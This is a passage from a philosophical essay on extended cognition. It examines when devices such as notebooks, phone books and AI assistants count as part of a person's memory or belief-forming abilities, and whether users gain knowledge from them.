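Carter and Kallestrup present a dilemma about (6) against the univocal view. If a single standard leaves (6) out, people will count as knowing too much. If the standard includes it, a device can't be part of a person's thinking unless that person endorses the device's reliability, which is more than thinking requires. This is a good argument if knowledge requires (6), but Palermos and Pritchard, for example, can avoid the dilemma by denying that it does.

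Carter and Kallestrup return to the point that one fixed list can't suit every person and system, this time as an objection to dualism. They admit that a dualist could use a different list for each system, and even introduce degrees, but say that then "her view begins to look a lot like the cluster view".

That underestimates what a dualist can do with lists alone, without weights or degrees. Suppose that a device must be reliably available and meet (2), (3) and (4) to be part of someone's memory, however seldom the person uses it. Then both Otto and Otto\*\* have beliefs in their notebooks, and Telo\* has none in his phone book. The Memoraid also qualifies as part of Otto\*'s memory, as the argument against the univocal view requires. A second list, for devices that produce beliefs, could include (5) and so exclude TrueTemp's thermometer.

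These lists can't express that Otto's notebook is more integrated than Otto\*\*'s, so the case for the cluster model rests largely on such comparisons. The lists may also meet counterexamples in time, as Carter and Kallestrup would expect.

### Aizawa on trust

Aizawa objects to the conditions themselves, whether they form a list or a cluster. He thinks trust has nothing to do with whether something is part of a person's memory. In the blog discussion he imagines Dan and Doubting Dan, who learn lists of nonsense syllables and repeat them after various delays. They give the same answers, but Doubting Dan is convinced that all of his are wrong. Aizawa says that the same memory is at work in both men, so trust shouldn't be among the conditions, even as an optional one.

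The cluster model handles this better than a strict list would, because Doubting Dan's memory can fail (2) and still be his. But the model still counts his memory as less integrated than Dan's, and if Aizawa is right, the two don't differ. Daniel Weiskopf suggests that a person who distrusts a memory still has it but doesn't believe it. This seems right, and it suggests that (2) is a condition for believing what a device supplies, not for the device being part of a memory. Carter and Kallestrup don't distinguish these conditions, since the memories they discuss are all beliefs.

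In a later chapter, summarised in NDPR's review of *Extended Epistemology* (2018), Aizawa argues that the trust-and-glue conditions are also too weak. Opie studies hard for an exam and scores 92. Otis copies the material onto notecards instead of studying, secretly looks at them during the exam and also scores 92. When the professor questions him, Otis says that his cards meet Clark's conditions and are no different from the calculators everyone was allowed to use, but she still fails him.

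The extra conditions don't obviously help here. Otis could have accepted what he copied as he wrote it down, and he knows that he is using the cards and considers them accurate, so he may meet all six conditions. Aizawa concludes that a cognitive capacity must involve representations with non-derived content, meaning content that, unlike that of written words, doesn't depend on anyone's conventions or interpretation. That would exclude both the cards and Otto's notebook.

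However, the exam is a poor test of where the mind ends. It is meant to show what students can do without notes, so the professor has reason to fail Otis wherever his thinking takes place. The reviewer makes the related point that education may have special rules for giving credit. A simpler difference is that Otto has long relied on his notebook, while Otis needs his cards for one exam.

### Heersmink's dimensions

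In an earlier account, *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, Richard Heersmink (2014) describes eight dimensions of integration. Four are the directions in which information flows between user and device, how reliably the user can access the device, how long the user has relied on it, and how far the user trusts its information. The others are how little attention the device takes to use, how easy its information is to understand, how far the user has tailored it to themselves, and how far using it has changed the user or the device.

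Like Carter and Kallestrup, Heersmink rejects necessary and sufficient conditions and says that higher scores mean deeper integration. But he doesn't add the scores up. He objects to treating some dimensions as more important in general, because people would then overlook the others, though he allows that some may matter more in particular cases. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, uses Heersmink's dimensions to place Otto's notebook high on a spectrum of integration, and a metro map that a visitor uses for a few days lower down.

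Scoring each dimension separately shows differences that a single overall degree hides. Otto writes in his notebook and later reads what he wrote, so information flows both ways, and the contents are tailored to his needs. Telo\* only reads his phone book, which is the same as everyone else's. This describes the contrast between them more fully than saying that one of them meets (4). None of Heersmink's dimensions depends on whether the user knows about the device, so the Memoraid could score highly on them even though Otto\* has never heard of it.

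However, Heersmink's account often doesn't rank devices by how integrated they are overall. If one device does better on trust and another on durability, nothing determines which is more integrated. He accepts that there is a large grey area between tools that merely help people think and things that are part of their thinking. A phone book that its owner always carries and never doubts, but has never written in, could well fall in that area. Heersmink's dimensions don't determine whether the owner already believes the numbers in it.

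## Knowledge gained through AI assistants

Carter and Kallestrup call the threat that Telo\* would count as knowing his whole phone book "epistemic bloat". They find it harder to accept than an explosion of mere beliefs, because they think knowledge is usually an achievement for which the knower deserves credit, and carrying a phone book around doesn't earn anyone credit for knowing thousands of numbers. They note that Katalin Farkas disagrees that bloat is worse for knowledge than for belief.

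### One entry at a time

Carter and Kallestrup make the case as favourable to Telo\* as they can. He endorses the book's reliability, which meets condition (6), whatever he believes because of the book is assumed to be true, and he has no reason to doubt it. He still doesn't know everything in the book, because a person can know only what they believe, and he doesn't yet believe the entries he has never looked at, since he hasn't endorsed them in the past (4).

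He can come to know the entries one by one. Once he has looked up the plumber's number and accepted it, he can know that number without knowing the electrician's on the same page. Carter and Kallestrup welcome this kind of growth in knowledge. They say much the same about a TrueTemp who finds out about his thermometer and endorses its reliability. He would know the temperature, and his knowing it would no longer be mysterious.

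This answer relies on (4) alone. Yet when Carter and Kallestrup argue against the univocal view, they say that (6) prevents epistemic bloat in Telo\*'s case. By their own account, he wouldn't know the whole book even if he met (6). So a defender of the univocal view could adopt (4) without (6) and still deny that Telo\* knows thousands of numbers, since (6) matters only for the entries he does look up.

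Bjerring and Pedersen (2014), in *All the (many, many) things we know*, are more willing to accept abundant knowledge. They argue that if minds extend into the world, and if reliability turns true belief into knowledge, ordinary people can easily have "restricted omniscience", or knowledge of everything within some limited field. They suggest that we should then recognise more than one concept of belief and more than one of knowledge. Telo\* might know the whole phone book in one sense and hardly any of it in another. That would remove the contradiction, but we would still have to decide which sense matters when we give someone credit for knowing, which is the sense Carter and Kallestrup care about.

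Carter and Kallestrup's own result has a different weakness because it is so ordinary. Everyone already agrees that people can learn a phone number by looking it up. Integration is supposed to add that the book is part of the ability by which Telo\* knows the number, but it isn't obvious that we need to say this.

### Two ways of using an assistant

Carter and Kallestrup mention smartphones, smartwatches and Google Glass, but not AI assistants, so applying their conditions to assistants goes beyond what they argue. It also requires distinguishing between when people use an assistant to store information and when they ask it for information they have never known.

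Suppose a user tells an assistant about appointments, addresses and her sister's allergy to penicillin, and asks for this information when she needs it. She always has the assistant with her and habitually uses it (1), believes what it returns (2) and gets the information easily (3). She accepted the information when she entered it (4), knows that she is relying on an assistant (5) and considers the assistant accurate (6). If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, there is a good case that the assistant is part of hers.

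Unlike Otto, she may have a good memory of her own. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, consider an Inga who could remember the museum's address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. They compare her to someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper but could have done it in their head. In their view, the unused ability makes no difference as long as Inga acts on what she reads rather than on her own memory.

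Unlike Otto's notebook, which shows him the words he wrote, an assistant composes an answer. Smart and colleagues built a system that does this. They cut 58 of Clark's publications into passages and converted each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, a program converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. A language model then writes the reply.

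When they switched the search off and asked the model to impersonate Clark, it answered some questions reasonably well, presumably because its training had covered his work. But on one puzzle about the predictive brain, it made a connection that is prominent in Clark's writing only when the search was on. So the replies seem to draw on both the stored passages and what the model had already learned.

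This complicates the past-endorsement condition (4). Suppose the user asks what to tell her sister's doctor, and the assistant mentions the penicillin allergy and adds a remark about related drugs. She endorsed the information about the allergy when she entered it, but she has never considered the remark about related drugs. The assistant combines a memory with new information in the same sentence, and she may not notice which is which.

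Smart and colleagues mainly ask whether the language model's own cognition, rather than the user's, extends into the database. They think it probably doesn't, because the surrounding program searches the database and passes the results to the model. That reason doesn't count against extending the user's cognition, since she asks for the information herself. Even an assistant that offers a reminder unasked might extend her cognition, since Smart and colleagues allow that Otto could perhaps keep his extended beliefs if a helper anticipated his needs and fetched the information.

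Condition (4) doesn't apply when the user asks a new question, because the assistant is producing a belief, not preserving one. The remaining conditions are easy to meet, so the assistant could be well integrated into the way she forms beliefs. But that doesn't mean she already believes every answer it could give. An assistant is even less likely than a phone book to store dispositional beliefs, since many of its answers don't exist until someone asks. Like Telo\*, she can at most gain knowledge one answer at a time.

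### Trust and accuracy

Whether the user gains knowledge depends on the assistant's accuracy, and (2) makes knowledge harder to gain. The less she questions the assistant's answers, the more integrated it is. But if she believes true and false answers equally readily, she can't tell from her confidence which ones she knows to be true.

A phone book is about equally accurate on every page. Suppose, by contrast, that an assistant is right 99 times in 100 about history but only 70 times in 100 about local tax rules. A user who trusts it on both subjects meets (2) for both, and she also meets (6), which concerns the reliability of the device as a whole. She can plausibly know the history but not the tax rules, yet none of the six conditions distinguishes the two cases. Carter and Kallestrup say that an ability must really be reliable to give knowledge, so they could treat the assistant's answers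 on each subject as coming from a different process. The user would then need to know which subjects the assistant is good at.

*A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, gives an example from March 2023. One of them asked Google Search and ChatGPT when the Mona Lisa was painted. Google answered 1503 and ChatGPT answered 1802. Assistants have improved a lot since then, but the example shows that a user needs background knowledge to catch a mistake. Anyone who knows that Leonardo was a Renaissance painter would reject 1802 at once.

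Pritchard and Palermos have this sort of check in mind when they say that a source gives knowledge once it interacts with the person's other faculties. The check works fairly well for Otto's notebook, because his entries concern his own life and a wrong one will soon lead him to the wrong street. It works less well for an AI assistant, because people often ask about things they know nothing about. Greater accuracy helps, but it also gives users fewer chances to learn what the remaining errors look like.

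Carter and Kallestrup expressly leave aside the "normative dimension" of endorsing a source as reliable, meaning the standards by which an endorsement can be right or wrong. So a user who endorses an assistant because it writes well meets (6) just as a user who has tested it for months does. This hardly matters for a phone book, since people rarely trust one because of how well it is written.

Heersmink and colleagues argue that people tend to trust a chatbot more the more human it seems, and that its conversational manner and use of "I" make it seem human. Users also can't see what data it was trained on or how it reaches an answer. Ideally, they would trust it exactly as much as it deserves, but they have poor evidence of how much that is.

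Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, suggests that fluent answers also mislead people about themselves, because they take the clarity of an answer for their own understanding. Adhikari proposes a model in which a person's perceived knowledge after each exchange rises with the fluency and novelty of the answer and the reassurance it gives, and falls when the answer reveals a gap in what they know. Actual knowledge changes differently:

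Kᵃₜ₊₁ = Kᵃₜ + γₛSₜ + γₑEₜ − δₒOₜ

Here Kᵃ is actual knowledge, S is the effort the person puts into synthesis, E is effortful recall or self-explanation, and O is the work they hand over to the assistant. The other letters are weights, which Adhikari has not estimated from data. The model therefore offers a hypothesis but no evidence for it. However, Adhikari cites earlier experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, in which searching the internet led people to overrate the knowledge in their own heads.

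A defender of extended cognition should object to the last term of the equation. If the assistant is part of the user's memory, storing an appointment in it doesn't reduce what she knows. The objection is much weaker when she hands over the work of understanding an argument, because she can store a conclusion without understanding the reasons for it.

People who mistake an assistant's knowledge for their own also raise a problem about (5), the condition that the user recognise the device as a source. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, stress the importance of source monitoring, the ability to remember where information came from. A user may know that she has an assistant and still recall something it told her last month as her own idea. She recognises the device as a source in general but not as the source of that belief, and Carter and Kallestrup state the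 condition only for the device in general.

Gutoreva and colleagues nevertheless want to treat AI as part of the user's cognition, and to make it safe by designing the person and the AI as a single system in which each constrains the other. They suggest measuring how closely the two are coupled by how much information each one's decisions carry about the other's. But a user who copied the assistant would score very highly. They warn against this kind of unreflective delegation, so they need to add something to the measure to distinguish such delegation from good integration. Condition (2) has the same defect, since someone who defers to an assistant on everything meets it perfectly.

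### Keeping an assistant under review

Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes an extra condition to deal with this, called maintainability. A person who uses an AI must keep evaluating whether it still meets Clark's three conditions, and stop using it if it doesn't. Oliveira's reason is that an AI system can change what its user believes and prefers, whereas Telo's phone book and TrueTemp's thermometer are passive. Oliveira cites research suggesting that recommendation systems can shift people's taste in music although nobody designed them to.

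Oliveira argues that without continued evaluation it wouldn't matter whether the device became unreliable later. This doesn't follow, because a condition can apply at every moment without anybody checking it, just as a bridge has to be strong enough every day, not only on the day it's inspected. If an assistant stops being available, it fails (1) whether or not the user notices.

A better argument for the proposal is that a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, whereas Otto's notebook doesn't change unless someone writes in it. A user who endorsed the old version's accuracy on good evidence may have no evidence about the new one. If (6) requires a good endorsement, the user has to keep that endorsement up to date.

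But constant evaluation would conflict with the unquestioning trust in (2). This is Clark's hygiene dilemma again, and it probably has the same solution. The user could check the assistant now and then, or stay alert to signs of trouble, and otherwise use it without thinking. Oliveira also wants AI systems to have an off switch, though this helps only if users can tell when to use it, and advises people not to couple their minds with AI until we understand it better.

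### Witnesses and instruments

Perhaps we don't need integration to explain how people learn from assistants. We can learn the temperature from a thermometer on the wall, or the way to the station from a passer-by, without either becoming part of our minds. Heersmink and colleagues start from the comparison with the thermometer. They class beliefs formed from a chatbot's output as a kind of instrumental belief and call them "computational beliefs", a term from Jumbly Grindrod. They add that a chatbot is more like a witness than other instruments are, because users can ask it follow-up questions and challenge its mistakes.

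Carter and Kallestrup accept a modest ability condition on knowledge, which requires only that the person's ability contribute. They prefer it to the stricter version partly because of cases of testimony, in which someone gains knowledge mainly through another person's competence. When someone asks for directions, choosing a sensible passer-by and being able to notice if the directions sound absurd may be enough of a contribution. If so, a user who picks a good assistant and would notice an absurd answer can gain knowledge from the assistant, even if it, like the passer-by, is not part of her.

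For new questions this seems the better account. It explains the same knowledge without any claim about where the mind ends, and it rightly makes the user's choice of source and alertness to error central. It does less well with stored information. If the user already believes that her appointment is on Tuesday before she asks, as Otto already believes that the museum is on 53rd Street, then the assistant isn't telling her something new, as a witness would. Integration would explain that belief, unlike the comparison with a witness.

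### Naeem's Alexa case

In the examples so far, the user reads or hears an answer and accepts it. In her 2020 thesis, Naeem describes a closer arrangement, based on Amazon's Alexa. An advanced AI is present in her home, phone, watch and car, and is assumed to meet the requirements for extending her cognition. It exchanges information with her brain's processes without her being aware of it. If the exchange is of the right kind, her brain and the AI may jointly realise one of her beliefs. Naeem asks whether such an exchange could also be enough for knowledge.

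She argues against Clark's proposal that the brain can do all the necessary checking without the person's involvement. She thinks it would let knowledge leak into the environment, and that as the AI adds further layers of extension, it becomes hard to say which beliefs are the user's. Any account of the integration that knowledge requires must therefore explain how these hidden processes connect with the whole person, even if the connection is weak and indirect.

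The case also challenges (4), though Naeem doesn't use it that way. If the user can have a belief that she never consciously endorsed, past endorsement isn't necessary for extended belief. Carter and Kallestrup's official view can allow this, since no single condition is necessary for some degree of integration. But they also rely on past endorsement to deny that Telo\* believes what is in his phone book. They would have to either deny that the user has the belief or say that the AI produces beliefs, in which case (4) doesn't apply. The second reply is risky, because an AI that produced beliefs without the user noticing could produce a great many. Naeem's conclusion is closer to theirs than the case first suggests, since she too wants a link to the person, and endorsement is one way to provide it.

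### Autonomous belief

In later work, Carter asks whether a belief that comes from an integrated device is really the person's own. In *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), he argues that knowledge requires autonomy as well as justified true belief. Tweedt, reviewing the book, explains that the knowledge must come about through the subject and not because an external device compels it. In *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, Sylvan says the book's bold claim is that this condition is independent of every other epistemic condition on knowledge, including justification.

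Under Carter's test, a belief isn't autonomous if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted their cognitive competences and, as a result, can't easily enough get rid of it. Someone who reads an assistant's answer and accepts it uses their own competences, and can usually drop the belief if they learn that it is wrong. An implant that turned the assistant's answers directly into firm convictions would produce beliefs that aren't autonomous. Gutoreva and colleagues think that AI already shapes people's thinking before they begin to deliberate, which might count as pre-empting their competences. But even if AI influences what people notice, they can still reject the beliefs that result.

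For devices that store beliefs, (4) already achieves much of what Carter wants. If a surgeon secretly added an entry to Otto\*'s Memoraid, Otto\* would not have endorsed it at the time. The new condition matters more for devices that produce beliefs, to which (4) doesn't apply. Carter and Kallestrup said in 2020 that TrueTemp would know the temperature if he endorsed his thermometer's existence and reliability. On Carter's later view, we must also ask whether the thermometer bypasses TrueTemp's competences and leaves him with beliefs he can't give up.

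Pritchard replies that the extra condition is unnecessary. He thinks extended knowledge has to come from the person's own cognitive agency, which already rules out a belief that somebody merely engineered into them. He adds that Carter's examples involve belief only in the broad, everyday sense in which delusions are beliefs, while knowledge requires a more restrictive kind of belief that excludes engineered convictions.

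Carter's test concerns how the person acquired a belief, whereas Pritchard thinks a belief can become autonomous later, by becoming integrated with the rest of what the person thinks. If a chip gives Otto\* the conviction that the museum is on 53rd Street, and he then finds the street on a map and walks there, Pritchard is surely right that he can now know the address. But Carter could answer that the map and the walk have given Otto\* new grounds for believing it, and that without them the conviction the chip gave him would still not have been knowledge.
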